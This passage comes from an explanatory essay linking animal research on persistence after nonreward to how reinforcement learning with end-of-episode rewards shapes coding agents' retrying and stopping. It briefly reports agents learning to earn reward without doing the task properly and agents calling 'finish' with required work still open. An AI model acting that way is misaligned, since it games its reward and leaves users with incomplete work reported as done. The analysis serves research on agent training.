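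If this result holds up, a failure increases persistence only when it follows the animal's own response. However, the experiment used only four birds, and on the first day of extinction they pecked unusually often at the two colors they later abandoned quickly. Seitz and colleagues measured the decline from that day and acknowledge that the burst of pecking accounts for much of the effect.

### Do rats learn the sequence?

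*The sequencing of trials during partial reinforcement affects subsequent extinction* (Harris, 2024) reports the most direct test of N-length. Rats learned to approach a food tray when a signal came on. One group had nonrewarded trials in runs of one or two, and the other in runs of three to five. Both groups had the same total numbers of rewarded and nonrewarded trials. The rats with the longer runs persisted more in extinction, as Capaldi's theory predicts. The rule $n = m/p$ cannot explain the difference, because $p$ was the same for both groups.

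But rats with the short runs showed no partial reinforcement extinction effect. This surprised Harris because, according to Capaldi's theory, a single nonreward followed by food should be enough to start turning the memory of nonreward into a signal to respond.

Harris tested a second prediction by interrupting the long runs with rewarded trials of a different signal. In Capaldi's theory, each of these rewards should replace the memory of nonreward, much as food between runway trials did in the 1963 experiment, and so cut a long run into short ones. The rats should then have persisted less, but the interruptions made no difference to their persistence.

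This alone doesn't refute the theory. Extra food also had little effect on the runway when rats ate it in a goal box of a different brightness, and food that follows a different signal may likewise leave a memory tied to that signal.

In *Learning about trial sequences disrupts the partial reinforcement extinction effect*, Jiao and Harris (2024) trained rats on a single fixed sequence of trials so that they could tell whether the rats had learned it. On an irregular schedule, a rat can't know which trial will bring food, so researchers can't tell from its behavior during training whether it has learned the sequences. Rats in one condition learned when to expect food but showed no extra persistence in extinction, while other rats persisted without having learned the sequence. Jiao and Harris concluded that learning the sequence is neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect.

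The rats that learned may not have used the sequence. If trials come at regular times, a rat can predict food from elapsed time. Wilcher and colleagues (2026) trained four groups of rats, varying both the timing and the order of rewards. For all the rats, one signal was always followed by food and another was sometimes followed by food. The rats predicted food from time intervals, not from the sequence of trials. In extinction, only the groups that had been unable to predict food kept responding longer to the partially rewarded signal.

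This is the most serious recent challenge to Capaldi's theory, and it raises the question of whether rats in the older runway experiments were using time. In Capaldi and Verry's experiment, food came on either the first or the last of five trials. On the later trials, a rat that had found food on the first trial had eaten within the past couple of minutes, while one that hadn't had last eaten at least 15 minutes earlier. The rats could have used the time since their last meal to decide whether to run fast, without remembering the individual trials.

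Jobe's results are harder to explain this way, because the rats learned to alternate only when they spent 120 seconds in the empty goal box, not 30. That difference should not matter to a rat that tracked only the time since its last meal. So at least some runway rats probably did use a memory of the empty box.

Another reason not to apply the new results directly to the runway is that Harris's rats got food whether or not they approached the tray, while a runway rat had to run to reach it. For Harris's rats, a wasted response took very little effort and a successful one earned no extra food. The modern experiments also come largely from one group. Justin Harris, at the University of Sydney, is an author of at least five of those described here.

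However, Capaldi's theory doesn't make an exception for Pavlovian conditioning, and his student Miller reported that N-length and N-R transitions mattered there too, so its supporters can't easily dismiss Pavlovian results only when they are unfavorable. A runway version of Wilcher and colleagues' experiment, with irregular gaps between trials, would be much more informative than further argument about the difference.

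### Uncertainty about reward

Harris, Jiao and Wilcher's team all propose that persistence depends on how uncertain the animal was about reward during training. For example, suppose two rats each find food on one trial in three. The first has learned that food always comes on the third trial, while the second cannot predict which trial will have food. In extinction, the first rat finds nothing on a third trial, which almost never happened before. The second rat has often found nothing, so it learns very little from another nonreward. The first rat should therefore stop sooner, although both had the same number of nonrewards followed by food.

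This explanation is close to Gallistel's, because in both an animal stops sooner when missing rewards are more informative. But under the uncertainty account, two animals on the same schedule can also differ in how soon they stop if only one has learned to predict the rewards.

Tyler, Wortz and Bitterman's rats on an alternating runway schedule learned to predict which trials would bring food, and they persisted less than rats on an irregular schedule. Capaldi attributed this difference to the longer N-lengths in the irregular schedule, but it could also be explained by the alternating rats' greater certainty about when to expect food.

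The uncertainty account has trouble explaining Harris's own result on run length. If the rats couldn't use the order of trials to predict food, rats given short runs and rats given long runs should have been equally uncertain, because food was equally likely overall. If they could use the order, short runs don't seem clearly easier to predict. With short runs, food was certain to follow two nonrewards in a row, but with long runs, a rat could be just as certain that a second and third nonreward would follow the first. Uncertainty would need a more exact definition before it could replace N-length as an explanation of this result.

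### Has the situation changed?

Other theories propose that during extinction, the animal works out which situation it is in. In these theories, the animal groups its experiences into *states*, such as "this tone brings food" and "this tone brings nothing", and learns about each separately. A large enough surprise leads it to infer a new state. The old learning remains intact, which would explain why an extinguished response so often returns.

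A.D. Redish and colleagues built a reinforcement-learning model of this kind. According to *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013), the simulated animal distinguishes states partly by the time since its last reward, and it shows the partial reinforcement extinction effect. After continuous reinforcement, a long gap without reward is new to the animal, so it soon infers that it is in a different state. After partial reinforcement, long gaps are a normal part of the state in which responding is rewarded, so the animal infers no change and keeps responding.

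In this model, the animal doesn't have to remember a sequence of nonrewards. The model can still explain why long runs of nonreward matter, since they produce longer gaps between rewards. It would also fit the 1963 feeding experiments, because a rat fed just before each rewarded trial never learns that running can lead to food after a long time without it.

*A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* also explains the effect as a shift in the animal's beliefs about hidden states. Such models are flexible enough to explain many findings after the fact, so experimental tests of their predictions are more valuable than explanations of known results.

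Gershman and colleagues ran an experiment on fear in rats. They first paired a tone with a foot shock three times. The next day, the rats heard the tone 24 times. One group received no more shocks. A second group received five at increasingly long intervals, and a third received five at increasingly short intervals. For all three groups, the last nine tones came without a shock.

If a sudden change makes a rat infer a new state, the group with increasingly rare shocks should have been the least likely to infer one, so their original fear memory should have weakened instead of surviving alongside a new one. The results supported this. Thirty days later, the rats in this group froze for 22% of the tone, compared with 28% in the group without shocks and 34% in the group with increasingly frequent shocks. In a second experiment, the rats received two unexpected shocks after extinction and heard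 the tone again the next day. The group with increasingly rare shocks then froze for 32% of the tone, compared with 54% in the group without shocks and 56% in the group with increasingly frequent shocks.

The order of the shocks mattered even though two of the groups received the same number. This is good evidence that animals respond to how abruptly conditions change, but Gershman and colleagues note that the effect differs from the partial reinforcement extinction effect. They predict that partial reinforcement during training will also make an extinguished response less likely to return.

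Two other findings complicate the idea that partially rewarded animals persist because extinction resembles their training. In Chan's thesis, exposure to nonreward before training did not affect how quickly rats learned either a partial or a continuous schedule. Chan argues that if similarity were the whole explanation, it should have worked in both directions. Chan also found greater persistence after partial reinforcement when food continued at a much lower rate instead of stopping. *Delaying extinction weakens the partial reinforcement extinction effect* (2022) reports that the effect weakens when time passes between training and extinction. That would make sense if persistence depends on remembering the nonrewards of training and those memories fade, but it doesn't show whether the rat remembers a sequence, a probability or a state.

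### When the effect disappears or reverses

None of these theories can assume that partial reinforcement always increases persistence. Cazares (2025), in *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory*, paired tones with foot shocks in mice and repeatedly failed to find that partial reinforcement slowed the loss of fear. Changing the tone length, shock strength, number of pairings or proportion of tones followed by a shock made no difference.

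In one of these experiments, some mice heard 20 tones without a shock between two days of shock training, which is similar to a very long N-length. Capaldi's theory suggests that fear should persist longer when the shock returns after so many omissions, but these mice froze less in extinction. The long gaps between days may have affected the result, and Cazares suggests that freezing, as a defense against predators, could be less sensitive to schedules than searching for food. Earlier studies of fear in rodents had mixed results, although studies in humans have consistently found the effect.

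The null result for food in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* is harder to attribute to fear. When the rate of reward was matched, the probability of reward didn't affect extinction in the mice, but they had still learned the difference in probability. When a signal ended without food, they checked the food tray more if that signal normally brought food every time. Gallistel and Gibbon's account predicts this equal extinction, whereas the rat experiments favored an account based on trials. It isn't clear whether the species or some detail of the procedure explains the difference.

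*Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* describes toads that learned to cross a runway for a chance to sit in a pool of water. Those that found water every time kept going longer in extinction than those that found it only sometimes, which is the opposite of the usual effect. The paper attributes this to habit: the more often a response is rewarded, the stronger it becomes, as psychologists had once expected of rats. Whether a mixture of failures and rewards makes a learner persistent therefore depends on how it learns.

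The effect can also reverse when the same person or animal experiences both schedules. Hochman and Erev (2013), in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, report that partial reinforcement impaired performance in most laboratory studies with this design, and in field studies. Tree planters, for instance, were less productive under partial reinforcement, even when it paid more on average. According to Nevin's *behavioral momentum theory*, the results are mixed because less frequent reward weakens a response overall but also makes the start of extinction harder to notice, which slows the decline. Which of these is more visible depends partly on whether the experimenter measures total responding or how quickly responding falls. Rescorla's pigeons and Harris's rats showed the usual effect even though each animal experienced both schedules, so the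 design alone can't explain the reversals.

Hochman and Erev compared how partial reinforcement affects people's choices during training and in extinction. Twenty-four students repeatedly chose between two buttons and saw after each choice what both had paid. One button was the better choice during training, and the total reward for choosing it was the same under partial and full reinforcement. Partial reinforcement made the students somewhat more likely to keep choosing that button in extinction, but much less likely to choose it during training, and the effect during training was larger. In another experiment, partial reinforcement had a negative overall effect when the other button was fairly attractive and a positive one when it wasn't.

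The model that best explained these choices assumed that people recall similar situations and choose whatever worked best in them. It fitted the data best when situations counted as similar if their last four outcomes were the same. This is close to Capaldi's original idea and suggests that people may use the order of recent outcomes, even if the rats in Wilcher and colleagues' experiment did not.

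## What an end-of-episode reward does to failed attempts

The theories of animal persistence disagree about memory, time and uncertainty, but in all of them the animal learns from each trial as it happens. A coding agent in training learns only after its episode ends, from a single numerical reward. The rule that updates the agent's weights determines how that reward affects failed attempts, so much of the effect can be worked out mathematically.

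### One advantage for the whole episode

The rule is a *policy gradient*. Write $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces action $a_t$ when its context is $h_t$. After an episode of $T$ actions, the algorithm moves the weights in the direction

$$g = A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

Each term in the sum is a direction in which the weights could move to make one action more likely in the context where the agent took it. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the episode scored than a baseline. A positive $A$ pushes the probability of every action in the episode up, and a negative $A$ pushes it down. $A$ has no subscript $t$, so an edit that failed its test and the edit that finally passed have the same advantage.

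Many systems get the baseline by running the same task several times. The usual method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), set out in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It scores a group of $G$ episodes and computes

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of episode $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in episode $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$. A small coding model from 2026, *FrogNano* (2026), learned this way from groups of eight. Its training adjusted only the text that the model wrote, not the output of its tools. An error message therefore entered the update only through $h_t$, as part of the context for the next action.

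Suppose two episodes in a group of eight succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure has $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If one of the successes is the leap-year episode, both wrong rules and the correct one get +1.73. If the agent makes a sensible first edit in another episode but then gets stuck and fails, that edit gets −0.58, like everything else in the episode.

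A success has a larger advantage when successes are rarer in its group. The advantage is +2.65 with one success in eight and only +0.38 with seven in eight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards, the group's update is exactly $\sigma$ times the difference between the average direction of the successes and that of the failures. $\sigma$ is largest when half the attempts succeed. The variant Dr. GRPO skips the division by $\sigma$, which would change the example's advantages to +0.75 and −0.25 but keep their signs the same.

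Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *rStar2-Agent* that this scoring encourages mistakes, because a model trained this way "treats errors as acceptable". They trained models to solve mathematics problems using Python code. In episodes that ended with a correct answer, the share of tool calls with errors fell at first under ordinary GRPO, then levelled off at about 15% for one model and 10% for another.

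Over many episodes, the rule should still discourage mistakes, since an episode with a correct first edit succeeds more often than one that needs a repair. But the difference may be small. If 95% of episodes with a failed first edit eventually pass, the mistake lowers the expected reward by at most 0.05.

### Continuing or stopping

The choice that matters for persistence comes just after a failure. Suppose all eight episodes in the example fail their first test and then go as follows:

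| Episodes | After the first failure | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Continue and eventually pass | 1 | +1.73 |
| 4 | Continue and never pass | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | Stop and submit the failing code | 0 | −0.58 |

The average advantage is $(2 \times 1.73 - 4 \times 0.58)/6 \approx +0.19$ for continuing and −0.58 for stopping. The update therefore makes continuing more likely, even though four of the six episodes in which the agent continued ended without success.

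The general rule has a simple form. Let $q$ be the share of episodes that continue at this point, and let $V_c$ and $V_s$ be the success rates of the episodes that continue and those that stop. If a single adjustable number controlled the choice (the log-odds of continuing), the group would push it by

$$q(1-q)\,\frac{V_c - V_s}{\sigma}.$$

In the example this is about 0.14. This is an idealization, because real models use the same weights for many choices, but it shows the direction of the effect. Training makes continuing more likely whenever episodes that continue after a failure succeed more often than episodes that stop there.

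Trying again after a failed test is usually better than stopping, because code that fails a valid test earns nothing. But the agent may have written the failing test itself and got it wrong. If the code was already correct, stopping would have earned a reward of 1, and further edits could break it.

How much is a retry worth? Say each attempt on a solvable task succeeds with probability $p = 0.3$, and the agent continues with probability $q = 0.8$ after each failure. The value $V$ of continuing is the chance that the next attempt succeeds, plus the chance that it fails and the agent continues again:

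$$V = p + (1-p)\,q\,V, \qquad V = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)q} = \frac{0.3}{0.44} \approx 0.68.$$

Stopping has a value of 0. As training raises $q$, the value of continuing rises because the agent is more likely to follow one retry with another. At $q = 0.95$, that value is about 0.90. The pressure to continue weakens only because the factor $q(1-q)$ shrinks when hardly any episodes stop early.

Training can make an agent more willing to retry without lengthening its episodes, because it also improves the attempts. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), for instance, the median number of agent steps on one coding benchmark fell from 150 to 98 after reinforcement learning.

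### If some tasks are impossible

Now suppose that 20% of tasks are impossible and the agent can't tell which ones except by failing. After $k$ failures, the probability that the task is solvable is

$$b_k = \frac{0.8 \times 0.7^k}{0.8 \times 0.7^k + 0.2}.$$

| Failures so far | Chance that the task is solvable | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
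| 8 | 0.19 | 0.056 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.030 |

After ten failures the agent should be fairly sure that the task is hopeless, but with an outcome reward, an eleventh attempt still has a 3% chance of earning a reward of 1, while stopping earns 0. So continuing is always better unless each attempt lowers the reward.

If each attempt reduces the reward by 0.05, another try is worthwhile only while its chance of success exceeds 0.05. The chance is above 0.05 after eight failures but not after nine, and each further failure would only lower it, so it is best to stop after nine. With a penalty of 0.10 per attempt, the best stopping point is six failures, and with a penalty of 0.01 it is fourteen.

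This depends on the training set including the impossible tasks. If a developer removes them, every attempt in this simple model has a 30% chance of success no matter how many have failed, so stopping is never the best choice with a penalty of 0.05. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so a long string of failures would still be some evidence that a task is very hard.

A developer might instead give a reward of 1 for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. After five failures, an immediate report is correct with probability 0.60. If the agent makes one more attempt and reports only if that fails too, it earns the reward with probability 0.72. It still earns the full reward on impossible tasks by reporting later, and it solves some of the others. After $k$ failures, one more attempt adds $0.3\,b_k$ to the expected reward, the same as when reports earn nothing. If each attempt subtracts 0.05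 from the reward, the best stopping point is still nine failures.

Early in training, the report reward might instead encourage early reports. An agent that never reports later would earn only about $0.40 \times 0.68 \approx 0.27$ by continuing after five failures, compared with 0.60 for reporting immediately. This difference disappears once the agent has learned to report at the end. To keep encouraging early reports, the reward would have to be smaller for late ones.

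### The costs that developers impose

Some recent training methods do penalize long episodes, but developers have good reason to be careful, because the penalty can also lower the success rate. In *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026), a length penalty reduced the average number of turns on a search task from 5.41 to 4.66, and the success rate fell from 29.5% to 22.6%. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), the drop was smaller for an agent that judges code. With a penalty applied continuously, its median number of turns fell from ten to seven and its success rate from 62.3% to 59.1%.

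The usual remedy is to exempt failures. The main method in *Beyond the Verdict* penalizes an episode only if it earns at least 0.9, is long compared with the best episodes in its group, and belongs to a group in which at least a quarter of the episodes share the top score. *FrogNano* gives a successful episode of $n$ tokens the full reward up to a free allowance $N$, and beyond that

$$R = 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N),$$

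where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Every unsuccessful episode gets 0, whatever its length.

A penalty applied only to successes favors short solutions, but it doesn't reward giving up. An agent that has failed nine times earns 0 if it stops. A tenth attempt might earn a reduced reward, which is better than 0 as long as the penalty is less than the one point for success.

The penalty in Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a commercial coding model, also counts turns and tool calls, and the report describes no exemption for failures. With $x$ as a weighted sum of tokens, tool calls and turns, the penalty is

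$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-r}-1}{k(1-r)},$$

where $k$ and $r$ set how quickly the curve flattens. Cursor chose this shape so that the model would be quick on easy tasks and spend longer on hard ones. The cost of one more unit of effort is $(1+kx)^{-r}$, which falls as $x$ grows. With $k = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, for example, extra effort at $x = 8$ costs a third of what it costs at the start. On an impossible task, then, each retry adds less to the penalty than the one before.

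Developers also disagree about whether to train on episodes that run out of steps, time or context. *DeepSWE Preview* describes a coding agent whose training leaves them out of the update. This can favor persistence because, in a group with some successes, an episode that stops and submits failing code has a negative advantage, while one that retries until the budget runs out adds nothing to the update. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that with the same exclusion, rewards declined until training collapsed, which it attributes to a different starting model and harder data. *LEGO-RL* (2026) keeps these episodes with whatever score the grader gives them, and Cursor also keeps episodes that exceed the maximum length.

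In *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025), a search agent gets a reward of −1 if it exceeds the turn limit without submitting an answer. This gives it a clear reason to stop before the limit, but no reason to stop much earlier, because the limit is the only deadline.

### When every episode fails

If all eight episodes in a group score 0, each reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is 0 and the reward produces no update. An impossible task always has this result under a plain outcome reward, so the agent can fail it thousands of times in training without becoming any more likely to stop. Extinction differs because nonreward itself changes the rat's behavior.

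A different baseline would not solve the problem. As Bay and Yearick explain, for any baseline $B$ that doesn't depend on the sampled answer, the expected update is the gradient of the success probability:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-B)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right] = \nabla_\theta \Pr(\text{success}).$$

If a task is impossible, the success probability is 0 for every setting of the weights, so the gradient of that probability is also 0. A single batch might still change the weights, but these changes average out and don't favor stopping. The original GRPO also has a separate term that pulls the model toward an earlier version of itself regardless of reward, which may move the weights slightly but provides no evidence about whether to give up.

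Groups that produce no update are common even when the agent can solve the task. If each episode succeeds with probability $s$, all $G$ episodes in a group have the same outcome with probability $s^G + (1-s)^G$. For a task that the agent solves 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no success. Bay and Yearick estimate that, on a large set of mathematics problems, all eight episodes would have the same outcome in 44% of groups. *LEGO-RL* reports similar figures for coding agents. The proportion stayed near 43% in one tool set-up and rose from 44.7% to 51.4% in another, where the rise came from groups in which every episode succeeded.

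One response is to keep sampling until the group contains both outcomes. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), this takes an average of

$$\frac{1}{s(1-s)} - 1$$

samples. The formula gives 3 at a success rate of 50%, about 100 at 1%, and no finite number at 0%.

Most developers therefore filter out groups or tasks in which every attempt gets the same result. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong and samples other problems to fill the batch. *FrogNano* also discards such groups, and it rewrites or drops tasks that the current model never solves. *LEGO-RL* selects tasks that a model solved one to three times in four trials. With a plain outcome reward, discarding all-failure groups mainly saves computing time, since they would have produced no update.

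Penalizing failed attempts makes a real difference. Suppose each attempt at an impossible task carries a penalty of 0.05, and four episodes give up after five attempts while another four give up after fifteen. Their rewards are −0.25 and −0.75, which become advantages of +1 and −1. Training on this group would push the agent strongly toward giving up sooner, but a filter that checks only whether the task was solved would discard the group.

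The advantages would still be +1 and −1 if each attempt reduced the reward by only 0.0005, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Cursor skips this division because it gives small differences in behavior far too much weight when all the episodes are equally correct.

An agent also risks learning to stop from tasks that only look impossible. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found that in training on an unfiltered set of coding tasks, 20.7% of the groups of attempts had all-zero rewards. Of those groups, 68.8% came from tasks with hidden tests that wrongly reject some solutions. When the faulty checks were removed, 19.5% of the zero-reward solutions to such tasks passed. A penalty for failure would have discouraged effort on some tasks that the agent had in fact completed.

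### Credit for individual turns

An outcome reward can't distinguish a useful failure from a useless one, so researchers have looked for ways to score each turn. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) compared a single advantage for the whole episode with a separate advantage for each turn, in a simplified task where the agent could search at most twice.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, score search agents by how predictable the correct answer has become. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model computes the probability of the correct answer given everything in the context. From this the method derives $d_k$, the remaining gap after $k$ calls, which is larger when the answer is less likely. The basic credit for the next call is

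$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

A search that halves the gap earns a credit of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, one that adds nothing earns 0, and one that leads away from the answer earns a negative amount. The total credit depends only on the first and last gaps, so the agent can't increase it by padding the episode with extra calls. The full method also looks a few calls ahead and adds the usual outcome advantage.

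In the leap-year run, this kind of score would probably reward the attempt that failed on 1900, since the error message brought the agent closer to the right rule. Running the same failing test again would receive almost no reward. These scores would describe what the attempts contributed much better than +1.73 for each. Tao and colleagues' method can also learn from a group in which every episode failed, because the credits for individual calls remain when the outcome advantages are all 0. But it needs a correct answer to measure progress against, which an impossible task doesn't have.

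*TreeHCA* (2026) instead judges a turn by the outcomes of the episodes that continue from it, which comes close to measuring $V_c$ directly. But on an impossible task every continuation fails, so there is still no difference in outcomes to learn from.

A simpler option is to penalize errors in the turn where they occur. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) subtracts penalties for tool errors and long responses from that turn's advantage, and limits their combined effect to 0.25. In the group of eight, this would reduce the advantage of a failed tool call in a successful episode from +1.73 to +1.48, before a final rescaling. Training would still make the failed call more likely, but would reinforce it slightly less than the rest of the episode.

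Shang and colleagues rejected such penalties because they can discourage exploration early in training and lead the model to earn reward without doing the task properly. Their method instead runs 32 episodes per problem and trains on 16, choosing failures at random but favouring successes with few tool errors. The error rate in successful episodes had levelled off under ordinary GRPO but kept falling with this method, so at least some of the remaining errors were avoidable. In Capaldi's terms, the method removes from training many of the episodes that contain an N-R transition.

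*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026), by contrast, takes episodes with errors, has a simulator write a diagnosis of what went wrong, and lets the model try several times to recover from that point. If any try succeeds, training has created a failure followed by success where the original episode had only a failure.

Turn-level scoring has not replaced outcome rewards. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that exact step scores helped in a small grid world. On a tool-use benchmark where exact scores were unavailable, they found that two methods with denser signals did about as well as GRPO. For ordinary coding tasks, a single reward at the end of the episode is still a reasonable first model of training.

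### Capaldi's terms inside an episode

With the update rule in view, it is possible to check the parallel with Capaldi's theory term by term.

| Capaldi's theory | Agent in training | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of nonreward | Failed tests and error messages in the context | Good |
| Reward after nonreward | Success at the end of an episode with earlier failures | Good |
| N-length | Number of failed attempts before the success | Partial |
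| Trial | Attempt | Partial |
| Nonreward on a trial | No separate event in the update | Poor |
| Extinction | Impossible task | Poor |

The memory of nonreward is the closest match between Capaldi's theory and the agent's training. The agent's update changes $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of an action in a given context. After a failure, that context contains the error message. A successful episode therefore makes retrying more likely specifically when the context contains a failure, much as food turns the rat's memory of nonreward into a signal to run. An agent could in principle learn to retry after a failed test without becoming more reluctant to submit code that passed.

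The record is also more reliable than a rat's memory, at least until the context fills up. Cursor's model then writes its own summary, which a rat can't do, and continues from that. The final reward applies to the summary as well as to the actions, so if notes about failed attempts help the agent succeed, training makes such notes more likely.

N-length, the number of nonrewards in a row before a reward, fits agents less neatly. In Capaldi's account, food after three nonrewards strengthens running with the memory of three nonrewards. The rat's earlier runs, made with the memory of one or two, ended in an empty box. But an agent that succeeds on its fourth attempt gets the same advantage for continuing after the first, second and third failures, so one long episode strengthens retrying after each failure, not just the last.

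More basically, the agent gets only one score per episode. If it fails twice and then succeeds, the failures are part of the context, but the update gives them the same positive advantage as the success, so no nonreward precedes the reward. Conversely, a retry that passes its own test can get a negative advantage if the hidden tests fail at the end.

Unlike a rat in extinction, an agent working for a user can't learn to stop during the task, because its weights are fixed. How it responds to the errors that build up in its context depends on those weights, so if it stops after the tenth error, it does so because of something it learned before the episode began.

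The agent's attempts also differ from one another, whereas the rat's runs are much alike. In the leap-year run, the update would strengthen the third edit as a response to two particular error messages. The agent may learn partly to persist in general and partly to use the content of an error. An outcome reward strengthens both together, so we can't tell from a successful episode which one the agent has learned.

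Informative errors also make retrying more valuable. In the earlier example, if an error message raises the chance of success on the next attempt from 0.3 to 0.6, the value of continuing rises from 0.68 to at least 0.81, even if later attempts are no better. An agent trained on informative errors might be less inclined to repeat itself when the errors stop being informative, an effect that has no equivalent in Capaldi's theory.

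### Failures in other episodes

A group of eight episodes with two successes closely resembles a partial reinforcement schedule, because the agent runs the same task eight times and is rewarded on a quarter of the runs. One might naturally treat the six failures as the nonrewarded trials and look for N-R transitions between episodes.

Each of the eight episodes in the group starts with the same instruction and an otherwise empty history, so a successful episode's context contains no trace of failures in the other seven. The agent therefore has no memory of nonreward that could become a signal for continuing. The failures affect the update only by lowering the group's mean, which gives the successes a larger advantage. Capaldi's theory is about the order of rewarded and nonrewarded trials, but the order of the eight episodes has no effect on the formula.

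The same holds between training steps. The weights change, but they hold no record of the last episode's failure that the agent could use as a cue when a new episode starts. If an agent keeps no memory between episodes, a failure can be part of an N-R transition only if the success comes later in the same episode. We can therefore tell very little about an agent's schedule in Capaldi's sense from a task success rate of 25%. During training, one agent with that rate could have passed at the first attempt or not at all, while another passed only after several failed tests.

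Some agents keep a memory between episodes. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) distinguishes a fixed model with a temporary context, which doesn't learn continually, from systems that store written reflections and carry them into later trials without changing the weights. If a stored note records that the last attempt failed, and the next episode succeeds with that note in its context, the two episodes together contain an N-R transition. But the note could become a learned signal to continue only if training included the later episode with the note in its context.

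## What each account predicts when no attempt can succeed

Suppose a trained agent keeps working on the leap-year task with the unreachable file until its budget runs out. Its failures may have become cues to continue, but several other causes could produce the same behavior. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to change the agent's training or situation and see whether it makes more or fewer attempts.

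### Five reasons to keep going

The *sequential account* applies Capaldi's theory to agents. Training rewarded the agent for continuing when its context contained failures, so failures now make it continue. Capaldi reduced his approach to three questions: which memory became attached to the response, how strongly it was attached, and how similar it is to the memories present in the test. For an agent, similarity means how closely the failures now in its context resemble those that were there when it earned rewards.

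The *uncertainty account* comes from the recent rat experiments, in which only the animals that couldn't predict food showed extra persistence. If an agent could never tell during training which attempt would pass, one more failure gives it little new information.

In the *rate account*, the number of failures an agent tolerates grows as its trained success rate per attempt falls, following $n = m/p$. This rule is harder to apply to agents than to rats on a fixed schedule. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* points out that estimating a rate by dividing a count by a duration assumes the rate was constant during the count. An agent's success rate usually rises during training, so the account has to specify which part of training matters. If it is the latest part, an agent with a higher success rate late in training should give up sooner.

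In the *search-value account*, the agent continues as long as another attempt seems worth the effort. It needs only an estimate of its chances, not a learned reaction to failure, and a single error message can change that estimate completely. An ideal version of this agent would stop at the best stopping points calculated earlier. A real one may estimate more crudely, like Hochman and Erev's students, who seemed to choose whatever had paid best after similar recent outcomes.

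Timeouts can test whether models judge the value of a retry sensibly. When a tool call times out, the agent can't tell whether the call went through, so repeating it might carry out the action twice. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified if the agent has a guarantee that repeating the call is harmless or proof that the first call never ran. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra scored 40 out of 40 in one comparison. But when the available guarantees were vague, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often if "retry" was the first option listed. The order of the options doesn't change the value of a retry, so something besides search value affected these decisions, although the difference came mainly from two of the four tasks.

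According to the *imitation account*, agents keep retrying because of what they learned before reinforcement learning. Language models learn to continue text, including people's records of debugging, and developers often fine-tune them on example runs. Public records probably contain more bugs that were eventually fixed than bugs that were sensibly abandoned, because an abandoned attempt leaves less to publish. Developers add to this imbalance if they keep only the example runs that solved the task. A model could then learn that another try usually follows a failed test, even if nobody rewarded it for trying again.

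These examples also contain failures followed by success, so the imitation and sequential accounts can be hard to separate. One way to separate them is to test the same model on blocked tasks before and after reinforcement learning. If imitation explains the agent's persistence, the model should persist even before reinforcement learning.

Agents do not persist in every task, and any account of their retrying has to be consistent with that. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases, 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent called the "finish" command with required work still open, while 219 reached the action limit. A general tendency to keep working would not produce this result. The sequential account could explain it if the agents saw no clear failures that might act as cues, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

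### The predictions side by side

No one seems to have derived these predictions for AI agents, so each entry in the table is an inference from the account at the top of its column. "More" and "less" refer to how many times an agent attempts a blocked task.

| Change | Sequential | Uncertainty | Rate | Search value | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer runs of failure before success in training, with the same success rate per attempt | More | No change | No change | More, unless the errors show that the task is hopeless | No change |
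| Success always on the same attempt in training | Gradual decline after that attempt | Stops soon after that attempt | No change | Stops soon after that attempt | No change |
| Errors unlike those in training | Less | Unclear | No change | Depends on whether the error looks fixable | Depends on how people respond to such errors |
| Failure record removed before each retry in training | Less | No change | No change | Little change | No change |
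| Failure record removed during the test | More | More | More | More | Unclear |
| More impossible tasks in training | No change, or less if failed attempts carry a penalty | More, unless the agent can recognize them | More | Less, if attempts carry a penalty | No change |
| An explicit way to hand the task back | Little change | Little change | Little change | Less, if handing back has value | Less, if people would ask for help |

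Removing the failure record appears twice because the timing of the removal changes the predictions.

### Longer runs of failure

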